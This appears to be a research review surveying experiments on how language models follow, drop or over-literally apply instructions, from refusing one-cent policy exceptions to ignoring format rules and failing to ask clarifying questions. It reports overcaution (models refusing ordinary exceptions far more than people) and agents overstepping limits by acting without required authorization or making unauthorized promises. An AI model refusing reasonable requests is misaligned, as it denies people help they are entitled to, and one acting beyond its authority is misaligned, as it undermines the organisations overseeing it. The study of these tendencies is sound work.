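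The rock-paper-scissors experiment therefore needs the no-hint condition. If a model sticks with Sam longer with the hint than without it, slow learning alone can't explain the difference. The comparison can't distinguish obedience from trust, though, because the hint would encourage both. The hint may also affect what a model learns in the first 40 turns. A model that predicts Sam will be weak might never try Alex, and would then reach the reversal with no information about Alex.

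Changing the hint could help separate the remaining explanations. If the prompt said that Sam was not very good a year ago, a model that trusts its prompt should switch sooner, because the information is old. If the prompt said "Choose Sam", a model that obeys should persist more than it does with the original hint.

### One cent over the limit

The models playing rock-paper-scissors had to discover that the hint no longer applied. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) removed that difficulty by describing the problem in the prompt. In one scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10. The cheapest flour in the shop costs $10.01, and the model must say whether it would buy the flour.

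There were ten scenarios, each with a policy and six versions of a case that breaks it. In the flour scenario, the price ranged from $10.01 to $25. In December 2024, 303 people in the United States answered one version of every scenario, and the researchers gave the same questions to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People were often willing to make an exception:

| Policy | Case | People who made an exception |
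|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $10 for flour | It costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Wait at a red light | Someone ahead has fainted, and there are no other cars | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps today only to families with a monthly income of $150 or less | A family has $151 | 79.1% |
| Accept returned shirts only in their original condition | The shirt was torn when it arrived | 72.7% |
| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |

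People became stricter as the breach grew, and only 9.4 per cent would deliver a pizza 15 miles outside the limit. The models mostly refused however small the breach was. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and version, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48.

The flour scenario is a good example of literal following because the friend wants a cake, and it's hard to imagine that one cent matters more. Other scenarios are less clear. A shirt that arrived torn is arguably still in its original condition, so even a literal reader could accept the return. A welfare counsellor may have no legal power to overlook an extra dollar, so a model that refuses the claim may have understood the job better than the people who approved it.

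The answer format also made the models look less helpful than they might be in practice. They had to begin each answer with yes or no, so they couldn't reply only with a question. When GPT-4o refused to buy the flour, it suggested telling the friend about the price. A real shopping assistant could send that message before deciding, and the friend would probably say to buy the flour.

### Changing the models' decisions

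DiSorbo and colleagues first tried asking models to reason with an ethical framework, which changed the models' arguments more than their decisions. GPT-4o refused to buy the flour whether it was told to judge by consequences or to consider virtues. In the first case it wrote that spending the extra cent might upset the friend, and in the second that refusing showed respect and trustworthiness.

Prompting GPT-4o mini to analyse the policy and the exception step by step brought its refusal rates only slightly closer to people's. The methods section names the model as GPT-4o instead. For each of the 60 combinations, the researchers took the difference between the percentage of people who refused and the percentage of the model's answers that were refusals. The average difference fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

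Further training worked much better. The researchers trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's answers to a single scenario at a time, either as a bare yes or no or with the person's explanation. They then measured the average gap again, in percentage points:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
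| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Training GPT-4o on 50 answers with explanations helped more than training it on 303 answers alone. DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. But Gemini did slightly better when trained on answers alone, so that conclusion depends on the GPT-4o results, which cover only four or five scenarios because OpenAI's training service rejected the data for the rest.

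The improvement on other scenarios is more interesting, because a model trained only on people's answers about flour also moved closer to their decisions about torn shirts and late essays. It might just have learned to say yes more often, so the researchers checked whether its refusals rose and fell with the size of the breach, as people's did. They compared the models' refusal rates with people's in all 720 possible orders of the six versions, and the true order fitted far better than expected by chance. Since 50 short explanations were enough to produce such a change in GPT-4o, it probably already had much of the necessary understanding and wasn't using it.

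A model that gives the same answer every time can't match a group of people who disagree, so some of the original gap would remain even if a model always sided with the majority. On the pizza delivery 10.01 miles away, a model that always delivers is 40 points from the human figure, and one that always refuses is 60 points away.

The researchers set most of the original models to answer as consistently as possible but let the retrained ones vary, and this difference alone could have narrowed the gap. When they removed the variation, the GPT-4o model trained on yes-or-no answers refused 54 per cent of exceptions, and the Gemini model trained the same way refused 62 per cent. Both models were still much more lenient than the originals, so the training had also changed their decisions.

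### Exceptions in newer models

DiSorbo and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and more recent results don't show that models have simply become more flexible or more strict. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2025, updated August 2026), Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan asked 13 models whether someone had broken a rule. In one case, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers, and a blind man comes in with a well-trained guide dog, which breaks the wording of the rule without defeating its purpose. In another, a customer brings a badly behaved monkey, which defeats the rule's purpose without breaking its wording.

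The models gave weight to both wording and purpose, and their judgments closely followed those of people. This was also true of new cases that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended, so the models weren't just repeating published answers. Reasoning longer made no detectable difference for most models, but it led Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss to give purpose more weight.

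Both studies tested GPT-4o. It recognized a rule's purpose when judging someone else's behaviour, but refused far more exceptions than people did when it had to make the decision itself. Judging whether someone broke a rule is different from deciding whether to allow an exception, since a person could think that the guide dog breaks the rule and still let it in. But the contrast makes it less likely that GPT-4o refused exceptions because it couldn't recognize what rules were for.

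Newer models can also be stricter than experts. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro a legal problem that other researchers had set for 61 US federal judges. The task was to decide whether a car accident case fell under Kansas law, which caps certain damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which has no cap. The legally correct choice depended on where the accident happened or where the two people lived. Both models chose correctly every time, while the judges did so in 52 per cent of cases.

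The judges' decisions give little sign that they were making wise exceptions that GPT-5 missed. Their 52 per cent is close to what coin tosses would produce, and they didn't favour the more sympathetic side. Posner and Saran point out that a judge who departs from the formal law may be using legitimate discretion or pursuing justice, and that's still possible here.

Models working as agents often break rules rather than follow them too literally. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent depending on the model. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), agents in a simulated company often made decisions or promises that they had no authority to make. They passed 92.8 per cent of checks on technical work but only about 61 per cent of those on discretion and fairness. Professionals in the same role did about as badly on discretion, although they had to learn about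 an unfamiliar company on a clock that ran eight times faster than normal.

### When an organisation wants strictness

A company that hands decisions to software may want its policies followed even in awkward cases. A shop assistant who accepts one late return makes only a small exception, but software that accepts the same excuse from every customer has effectively changed the policy, and customers will soon learn which excuse works. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that rigidity may be better when exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. They also note that professionals might follow policy more closely than the members of the public they surveyed.

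Some evaluations count flexibility as a failure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) includes a marking guide in which an agent is marked down if a user persuades it to act against its stated policies. An agent that accepted the torn shirt after the customer pleaded for a refund could fail under that guide, even though its decision would match that of most people in the exceptions study.

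Too much flexibility with rules is dangerous. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests whether agents keep to a long company handbook. In one run, a model needed written authorization from two named people. It searched for the authorization, found none and went ahead anyway. An organisation can't rely on rules like that if its software treats them as optional.

Even when breaking a rule gives a good result, it can be hard to judge. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an agent that is required to use a calculator tool but correctly does a simple sum itself. Whether this is a fault depends on why the developer required the tool. If the aim was just to prevent mistakes, no harm was done. If the developer needs a record of every calculation, the agent has failed even though its answer is correct.

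A test of whether a model should make an exception therefore has to establish more than what the policy says:

- what the rule is for, and whether it is binding or only a default;
- whether the agent has the authority to make exceptions, or must refer them to someone else;
- what a wrong decision would cost in each direction, including the effect of repeating the exception for everyone;
- whether the agent can ask before it acts.

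The flour scenario leaves most of this open, but one more detail would make the right answer clearer. If the friend set the limit because another shop had overcharged them, the model should buy the flour at $10.01. If the friend has given the model only a $10 note to pay with, it can't buy the flour at that price. Adding such a detail is a practical version of the earlier test that states a rule's purpose.

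It would also help to ask the people who set the rules. DiSorbo and colleagues asked participants what they would do as the shopper, the loan officer or the airline agent, but the friend who set the $10 limit can better judge whether $10.01 is acceptable. The bank or airline might be much less forgiving than the friend.

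## Experiments in which models drop or override explicit instructions

In several experiments, models fail to follow short, clear instructions. They answer with a number when the prompt asks for a letter, keep using commas after a request to leave them out, and abandon an instruction after seeing a few replies that break it. These results suggest that capable models don't simply give instructions too much weight. Any explanation of why a model refuses to spend one cent over a friend's limit has to be consistent with them too.

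### An instruction against a pattern of replies

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests models on conversations in which the assistant has already broken an instruction. In one version, a user asks the assistant to answer every question with "USA", then asks factual questions, and the assistant replies "EU" each time. The researchers wrote these replies but presented them to the model as its own. After one to 50 such replies, the model answers a new question freely, which shows whether it follows the instruction ("USA") or the pattern ("EU").

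The study covered 13 models and two main kinds of instruction. Five fixed-output instructions asked for the same word or sentence every time. Eight task-based instructions asked for some work on each question, such as translating it into Russian when all the earlier replies were in French. The percentages show how often a model followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths of conversation:

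| Model | Fixed output | Task-based |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

When instructions called for fixed outputs, four of the 13 models followed them half the time or less after a single contrary reply, and most did by the third. The decline was more gradual for task-based instructions, which GPT-5.2 followed more than half the time until it had seen 43 contrary replies.

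Models might follow instructions to perform a task more often than instructions to give a fixed output because they have to think about the question, or because their replies vary and so leave no fixed phrase to copy. Camassa and Shiller tested these explanations separately in three models. One new instruction was to label each question "science" or "humanities", which takes thought but produces one word. Another was to write a few sentences about a random animal, whatever the question. GPT-5.2 followed the first 17 per cent of the time and the second 94 per cent, so variety seems to matter more for that model. But Llama 3.3 followed the label instruction 93 per cent of the time and the animal instruction 73 per cent, and both Llama models also did better with fixed outputs in the main test.

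General ability, as measured by GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, didn't predict which models would keep to a fixed output. When the instruction was to do a task instead, models that scored well on an instruction-following benchmark tended to keep following it for longer, though the link fell just short of statistical significance. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer link in a related test of 17 models, where the prompt's rule implied one answer and a nearby example suggested another. About a third of the models tended to copy the example. Most of the others followed the rule, and these models were also more accurate.

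Reasoning before answering greatly improved instruction-following in the two models that Camassa and Shiller compared. With fixed outputs, GPT-5.2 rose to 64 per cent, from a rate the paper gives as 10 per cent in one place and 17 in another. With tasks, it rose from 57 to 92 per cent. Hermes-4 70B, which had almost always followed the pattern without reasoning, rose to 68 per cent with fixed outputs and 60 per cent with tasks.

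### Whether following the pattern is a mistake

A user who asks for Russian, gets French 43 times and carries on without complaint may well be happy with French. In one reasoning transcript, Hermes-4 considered this, went back and forth over the conflict, decided that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction, and answered in French. This was a defensible judgment about the intended task.

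That explanation doesn't apply to another transcript, in which Hermes-4 noticed that the earlier "EU" replies broke the instruction and resolved to answer "USA" from then on, but still answered "EU".

Camassa and Shiller also told six models that the user had forced the earlier replies and would stop doing so. A model that had treated the pattern as a sign of what the user wanted should then go back to following the instruction. Compliance in the "USA" test rose from 14 to 54 per cent for Gemma-3 12B and from 8 to 35 for Gemma-3 27B, but only from 7 to 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Inference about the user therefore probably explains part of the effect in some models, and plain copying probably explains much of the rest.

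Llama 3.3 got worse with the explanation, falling from 100 to 52 per cent. A drop that large would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred, even with only 15 trials in total. The researchers nonetheless attributed it to noise, because they ran only 15 trials at each length. Naming the unwanted answer in the explanation may have been enough to make the model produce it.

Compliance also depended on what the model was told to say. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-output instructions 87 per cent of the time when the required output was a true statement or "I love being helpful", and 6 per cent of the time when it was "The earth is flat" or "I hate being helpful". Much of the apparent obedience in the first case may be the model saying what it was inclined to say anyway.

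How a model treats a rule can change even without a long run of replies. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a prompt redefines a word and a single later sentence uses it. The models applied the definition differently depending on how that sentence related to it.

When Camassa and Shiller asked models to predict their next reply before giving it, GPT-5.2's compliance with fixed outputs rose from 10 to 33 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 41 to 14 per cent. Because a question can change how a model responds to an instruction, there is good reason to ask about the writer's intentions in a separate conversation, as in the fourth of the earlier tests.

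### Instructions that go against habit

*Inverse IFEval*, the benchmark of counterintuitive requests described earlier, has separate scores for each kind of habit, and these differ a lot within a single model. In English, the largest Qwen3 model without reasoning scored 85 out of 100 when asked for code without comments, but only 22 both when asked to avoid ordinary formatting such as lists and when asked to get some answers wrong on purpose.

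Other models do poorly on different kinds of instructions. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B scored 72 on unusual formatting and 33 on deliberate mistakes, while Claude Opus 4 with reasoning scored 47 and 90. If both scores reflected one general tendency to break habits, the model that scored higher on one should also score higher on the other.

The benchmark has the same questions in English and Chinese. The largest Qwen3 model with reasoning scored 58 on deliberate mistakes in English and 95 in Chinese. The writer wants the same thing in both languages, so the model can't have dropped the English instructions because it judged them unimportant.

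In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and told them to reply with only the label of the right option. The labels were letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and nothing else changed. Average accuracy was 63 per cent with numbers, 42 with letters and 33 with Roman numerals.

The smaller of two Phi-3 models answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly when the labels were numbers, but almost none when they were letters. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, and changing the labels doesn't remove knowledge, so the model was evidently failing to reply in the required form. On a harder version of the test, 99 per cent of replies used a permitted label when the labels were numbers, compared with 51 per cent for letters and 44 per cent for Roman numerals. Many of the replies that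 didn't use a permitted label gave a number instead. When Lim and Lim accepted numbers as well, 13 models gave an acceptable label more than 80 per cent of the time, up from seven.

Adding three worked examples of the right format made no significant difference. This is surprising because in the previous experiment a single example of the wrong reply was enough to turn some models away from an instruction. Examples, then, aren't always more effective than instructions, and here the preference for numbers often persisted despite both.

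The scoring may make some of the failures look worse than they were. It required an exact match, so "A. Bladder" would count as wrong although any reader would understand it. Another test left the options blank, and models asked for a letter scored below chance. But a model that pointed out the missing options would have scored zero, even though that was the most useful reply available.

The study also used compressed versions of the models and excluded commercial ones, which Lim and Lim say follow instructions better. At least one of its figures must be wrong, because it reports 53 per cent accuracy with Roman numerals for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the harder test, but only 16.5 per cent of that model's replies were permitted Roman numerals. The preference for numbers appears in too many models to depend on that entry.

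### Rules about the reasoning itself

Over-specified prompts often say how to work, and a model that reasons before replying could apply such rules in its reasoning or in its reply. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *ReasonIF*. They gave six open models 300 questions, each with one rule: use a certain language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capital letters, or avoid commas. The rule applied to the model's reasoning before its reply in one condition, and to reasoning it had to write out in the reply in the other.

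The models followed the instruction 57.3 per cent of the time in the reply and 15.6 per cent in the reasoning. The best model, a version of Qwen3-235B, reached 78.7 and 25.0 per cent. No model produced any reasoning entirely in capitals or in JSON. When told to use fewer than five words to reason about 10 + 5, DeepSeek-R1 broke the rule by restating it, beginning, "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words."

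Some of the 15.6 per cent is probably luck. Of the 52 language rules, 14 asked for English, and the researchers set the word limits so that about a fifth of ordinary reasoning would meet them. A model that normally reasons in English, uses commas and ignored every rule would therefore score about:

(14 + 0.2 × 53) ÷ 300 ≈ 8 per cent

Misunderstanding of the prompt may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to be the main problem. The instruction was "Format your reasoning according to the following rule", which a model could reasonably apply to the working it shows the user. Kwon and colleagues then told models that had failed that their "reasoning trace" had broken the instructions, and let them try again. Average compliance rose by 16.6 points but stayed below 45 per cent for every model. Part of that rise came from shorter reasoning on the second attempt, which made the word limits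 easier to meet.

Compliance in the reasoning also fell as questions got harder. The researchers compared five sets of questions, from school mathematics to competition problems, and found an average correlation of 0.78 between a model's accuracy and its compliance on each set. With only five sets, the correlation for a single model would need to be about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test. But all six models showed the same tendency, and it remained after the researchers controlled for longer reasoning on harder questions.

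Hard questions also seem to reduce compliance with rules in the reply. Qwen3-235B's compliance was 69.8 points higher in the reply than in the reasoning on GSM8K, but only 26.2 points higher on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. If its compliance in the reasoning was lower on AIME, its compliance in the reply must have been more than 43 points lower. This looks like the same competition between following rules and solving the problem that SustainScore measures, except that here compliance suffers rather than problem-solving.

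Rules about commas and capitals affect only how a model writes its reasoning, and *ReasonIF* doesn't test whether models use a prescribed method. A model could ignore such rules and still let a ban on common sense change how it reads a question, as GPT-5 may have done under Khan's prompt.

### How compliance decays as rules accumulate

Adding rules usually lowers compliance, but the cause is hard to isolate because rules can interfere with each other. For example, a length limit makes it harder to include ten keywords. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) estimates this interference by having a model respond several times to each pair of instructions and counting the conflicts. It attributes the decline partly to these conflicts and partly to the number of instructions.

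In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, texts made of random one-syllable nouns and lists of one to 256 rules. A rule such as "lake -> stone" means replacing every "lake" with "stone". Each rule applies to a different word, so the rules can't conflict, and the texts have no meaning to misread. A program checked all 642,430 required replacements across 2,958 prompts.

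Kutomanov fitted curves to the odds of a correct replacement, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the costs add up:

log-odds = starting level − cost of text length and position − cost of density − 0.43 log₂ m − 0.041 (r^0.74 − 1)

Here m is the number of rules, r is the position of the relevant rule in the list, and density is the share of distinct words in the text that have a rule. Each doubling of the list multiplies the odds of success by about 0.65. Going from one rule to 64 takes six doublings and cuts the odds to about a thirteenth, which would lower a success rate of 99.9 per cent only to 98.7 per cent. Position makes almost no difference within the first eight places, but rules in places 65 to 128 have about a third of the odds of the first.

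Density, the share of words that need replacing, matters far more. When the text had only eight different words and eight rules covered all of them, the model made about half of the replacements correctly. With eight rules and 64 different words, it made nearly all of them correctly, even though the text was longer. The number of rules in a prompt is therefore a poor measure of how much work they create.

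In a third of the prompts, the model completely lost track of its position in the text. This happened more often with long, dense texts, but the number of rules made no difference when length and density were the same.

Kutomanov puts the model's capacity at 37 to 38 rules for a 95 per cent success rate, or 18 to 19 when every word needs replacing. The calculation gives each added rule one penalty for lengthening the list and another for its position in it, then sums the penalties for all the rules until they use up the margin above 95 per cent. The capacity figures therefore do not mark the point at which one replacement in twenty starts to fail. They also assume a text so short that its length has no effect. The curves are more informative about the model than the capacity figures, and they show a gradual decline with no sudden limit on the number of rules.

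Earlier measurements reviewed by Kutomanov suggest that models often overlook rules in longer prompts rather than override them. Mittal found that compliance with accumulated format rules fell sharply, but repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored it to between 90 and 100 per cent. Mittal also found that a format rule cut one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 93 to 27 per cent, so following rules and solving a problem can interfere with each other.

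### Which instructions models drop and which they follow too closely

| Models often drop instructions that | Models often follow too closely |
|---|---|
| go against a habit, such as using lists or numbered answers | a single policy that decides a yes-or-no question, such as the $10 limit for flour |
| their own earlier replies appear to break | a hint about the situation, such as which opponent is weak |
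| govern the form of their reasoning | a rule about how to read the question, such as the ban on common sense |
| compete with many other rules or a hard problem | a requirement that a program can check, such as exactly five numbers |

The instructions in the right-hand column mostly appear alone or in small groups, and they directly affect the final answer. The rounding rule in the pizza prompt fits that description, so a model is unlikely to lose track of it. But a solver used to school problems about buses or boxes may round up out of habit, which would favour six pizzas.

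Habit can also make a model look more obedient than it is. Refusing to break a spending limit may come easily to a model whose training favoured caution, just as "I love being helpful" came easily to Claude Opus 4.6. But habit can't explain every case of literal following, because the familiar reading of the phone question gives 8, and GPT-5 followed the rules and answered 12.

### One tendency or several

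Models don't seem to have a single level of obedience in these results. If they did, a model that followed one kind of instruction too closely should also follow other kinds closely, and a model that dropped one kind should tend to drop the rest.

*ReasonIF* provides the cleanest evidence, because it gave the same models the same rules for the same questions and found that they followed them nearly four times as often in the reply as in the reasoning. Comparisons between studies are rougher but support the same conclusion. GPT-5.2 was almost completely rigid in the rock-paper-scissors game, following a hint despite 40 turns of contrary results. But without reasoning, it dropped fixed-output instructions after one or two contrary replies. GPT-4o mini refused far more exceptions than people did when applying a single policy, but it missed half of the required replacements when eight rules covered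 every word in a text.

Whether a model gives an instruction too much or too little weight therefore depends heavily on the instruction. A claim such as "GPT-5.2 is too literal" is incomplete without the kind of instruction it applies to.

Following instructions too literally and dropping them could still stem from one weakness, a failure to weigh each instruction by its purpose. A model that weighed purpose would buy the flour and would also answer with a letter when software needs one. If the weakness is shared, habit, copying and overload could determine which error appears. But the errors could equally have separate causes. These experiments can't settle this because none of them varied how much breaking the rule would matter to the user.

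These experiments are weak evidence that models discount detail they judge unnecessary, because most of the failures look more like overlooking a rule or being unable to carry it out. The case closest to a deliberate choice is Hermes-4's conclusion that the user must have meant French.

Dropping a rule can also make a model that follows instructions literally look as if it understands the task. If the host put the rounding rule among dozens of others, an overloaded model might drop it and order six pizzas, and anyone scoring the answer would mistake the omission for good judgment.

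## Experiments on whether models know what the writer meant

Whether a model follows or drops a rule may not show how well it understood what the writer meant. A model that orders five pizzas may not have worked out what the host wants, or it may have worked it out and not used it. Three studies from 2026 address this question. In the first, models follow instructions from two speakers, only one of whom omits only what a builder can guess. The second counts how often models answer prompts when they should ask a clarifying question, and the third looks for the sender's intention in a model's internal activations.

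### Two speakers who leave things out

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had models build small structures from coloured blocks by replying with coordinates. Two fictional speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, each gave 20 instructions, of which eight included every detail and 12 left out a colour or a number. For example, after asking for three blue blocks, a speaker might say "stack two blocks to the left of the tower you just built", and most people would use blue again.

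That kind of inference was always right with Pia, but with Lisa it was wrong for eight of the 12 incomplete instructions. Nobody told the models about this difference, but after each attempt they saw the structure the speaker had in mind. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The table covers only the incomplete instructions, and its confidence figures come from the study's regression.

| Model | Made the inference with Pia | Made the inference with Lisa | Confidence with Pia | Confidence with Lisa |
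|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 3.36 | 2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 3.35 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 2.92 | 2.62 |

The results with Pia count against the simplest explanation of literal behaviour, that models understand only the literal meaning of the words. All three models filled in what was left unsaid as a person would, without being given examples or advice.

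The results with Lisa are harder to judge, because the usual inference was probably still the best guess. It was right a third of the time. If the speaker might have meant any of four other colours, each of those would be right only about a sixth of the time. So GPT-5.1 and Gemini probably gained nothing by guessing differently, and Claude's building choices were reasonable. But Claude's confidence rating of 3.25 out of 4 was too high for inferences that the feedback showed were wrong two-thirds of the time.

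When a speaker is literal, people tend to keep making the same inferences but with less confidence. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues had 96 people identify objects from ambiguous messages sent by a literal and a pragmatic partner. People mostly chose the same way with both, but with experience they grew less confident with the literal partner and more confident with the pragmatic one. People's confidence also depended on the speaker in the block-building task, more than any model's did. GPT-5.1 came closest to the human pattern. Gemini's mistrust of Lisa carried over to Pia, which rarely happened with people.

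Bila and colleagues chose these three models after a pilot, partly because the models' confidence dropped when an instruction was ambiguous. They left out Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1, which built about as accurately but reported maximum confidence throughout.

### When a question costs points

In a second experiment, a model could ask one question per instruction before building. It gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking a question. A builder who guesses correctly with probability p expects 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10 points. One who asks and then builds correctly gets 5, so asking is better whenever p is below 0.75. With Pia, p is close to 1, so a builder should never ask. With Lisa, p is about a third, so guessing loses 3.3 points on average and a builder should always ask about an incomplete instruction.

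The last column below is calculated from the reported averages. The first row is for a perfect builder who already knows what both speakers are like.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect builder | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |

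Gemini asked about almost every gap and was penalized so heavily for its questions that it scored below GPT-5.1, which asked hardly any. None of the three models distinguished much between the speakers. The evidence is thin, though, because the study's total of 168 questions implies only four sessions per model.

GPT-5.1 may have noticed the gaps even though it didn't ask about them. In the pilot, where asking carried no penalty, models asked about nearly every incomplete instruction. GPT-5.1 had also been less confident with Lisa in the first experiment, but it still didn't ask when each question would have gained it about eight points.

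People did distinguish between the speakers, asking questions on 37.1 per cent of trials with Lisa and 27.5 per cent with Pia. But those figures exclude the half of participants who never asked a question. Those who did ask faced no penalty for asking and got no answers, so their task was not quite the same.

Afterwards, the models said that Pia's instructions were easier to follow and that Lisa left out more, though both left out the same amount. Claude came closest to describing the real difference. It wrote that Lisa "sometimes assumed I would infer colors or stack heights from context" and that this had led to misunderstandings. Yet it had asked Lisa only about one more question than it asked Pia.

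### Why reading too much in is a comprehension failure too

Lisa doesn't mention a colour, so a builder who becomes literal with her treats the colour as unknown and asks about it, or at least doubts the guess. This differs from the pizza order, where being literal means obeying the words at the expense of their purpose.

Lisa has a particular structure in mind, and after a few rounds of feedback the builder has good evidence that when she doesn't mention a colour, she doesn't mean "the same as before". A builder who still assumes she does has misunderstood the task, and is building what a typical speaker would want instead of what Lisa wants. A model makes a similar mistake if it always rounds the number of pizzas up, even after the host says that extra slices are on order. Always looking past the literal words is no better than always following them, because neither habit depends on what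 the writer meant.

Claude's 92.4 per cent success rate with Pia is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Claude made the usual inference equally often with both speakers, so it could have been following a rule such as "repeat the last colour".

A model might fail with Lisa because it never learned what she was like, or because it learned but didn't act on it. Telling the model what she is like would help separate these two explanations. If Claude still didn't ask Lisa more questions after being told, slow learning could not be the reason. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) used prompts of this kind in another building game, including one that told the builder to read each message "at face value".

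### Prompts that call for a question back

Lisa's instructions each lacked one detail. Gupta (2026) tested a wider range of defective prompts in *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*. Over-compliance here means giving a substantive answer when the prompt calls for a clarifying question, a refusal or a postponement. The 400 prompts were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Four models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, answered each prompt under two system prompts, and a rule-based program sorted the 3,200 replies into nine categories.

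The models over-complied between 58.0 and 98.8 per cent of the time. One of the two system prompts told them to seek clarification, but only GPT-4.1 mini over-complied less often with that prompt.

The first analysis also found that Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other models, produced a run of refusals on ambiguous prompts. This finding did not replicate when Gupta repeated the work with a separate session for each prompt. The refusals had come from giving the model the prompts one after another in the same conversation. That fits Camassa and Shiller's finding that models copy their own earlier replies, since one refusal could make the next more likely.

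Over-compliance remained common in the new analysis, which added repeated runs, more human checking and a stricter definition of the term alongside the broad one. The definition matters because answering an ambiguous prompt isn't always a mistake. If someone asks when a television series starts without naming a country, giving the date for the most likely country and stating that assumption may be more useful than asking which country they mean.

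Counting replies can't show whether a model noticed a defect in the prompt, because a model that answers a contradictory prompt may have missed the contradiction, or seen it and picked a side. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) separately tested whether models notice a defect and whether they act on it. They gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version.

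Most of the models could recognize ambiguous questions when asked to, often 60 to 80 per cent of the time, but they nearly always answered those questions when simply given them. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so in only about 5 per cent of replies to ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers people rate as helpful, so models learn not to express uncertainty.

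That gap is probably smaller than it looks, because many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. A model that calls most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones without understanding them. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly classifying about 90 per cent of clear questions but at most 27 per cent of ambiguous ones. Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous also prompts it to look for ambiguity, a problem that examining the model's internals avoids.

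### A probe for what the sender wants

Some people who show a chatbot something they have made want it admired, and others want it criticised. A model that suggests improvements to everyone misses what the first group meant. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Alex Kwon (2026) tested whether models detect this difference even when their replies ignore it.

The test used 60 objects and two messages about each. Both messages about a birdhouse, for instance, ended "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Before that, the sender expressed pride in the work in one message and asked for blunt criticism in the other.

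Kwon ran the 120 messages through Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and recorded its activations at the last point before it would start to reply. Models process text in a stack of layers, so each layer gave a separate set of numbers. Kwon compressed each set to at most 40 numbers and trained a probe on them by logistic regression:

P(wants recognition) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the compressed activations, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit the labelled messages. The probe does little more than take a weighted sum, so it has limited capacity to compute the intention on its own.

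A probe can also succeed by picking up something other than intent, and most of the study's controls deal with that:

- **Luck.** With shuffled labels, the probe never did better than 61 per cent in the layers reported.
- **Wording.** Each intention had eight phrasings, and the probe trained on seven pairs and was tested on the eighth. A classifier that only counted words scored 48 per cent on this test, no better than guessing. The probe scored 74 per cent at layer 6 and 100 per cent at layer 24 of 36.
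- **The presence of a request.** Only the senders who wanted criticism had asked for anything. When the others also made a request, such as "please just celebrate this with me", the probe's best layer still scored 96 to 100 per cent in four models, against 69 per cent for counting words.
- **Tone.** In another version, senders only hinted at what they wanted, for example by saying that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. The probe scored 87 to 95 per cent across six models, but birthdays are also warmer than portfolios. A probe trained on warm messages and tested on neutral ones scored 83 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B and only 63 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

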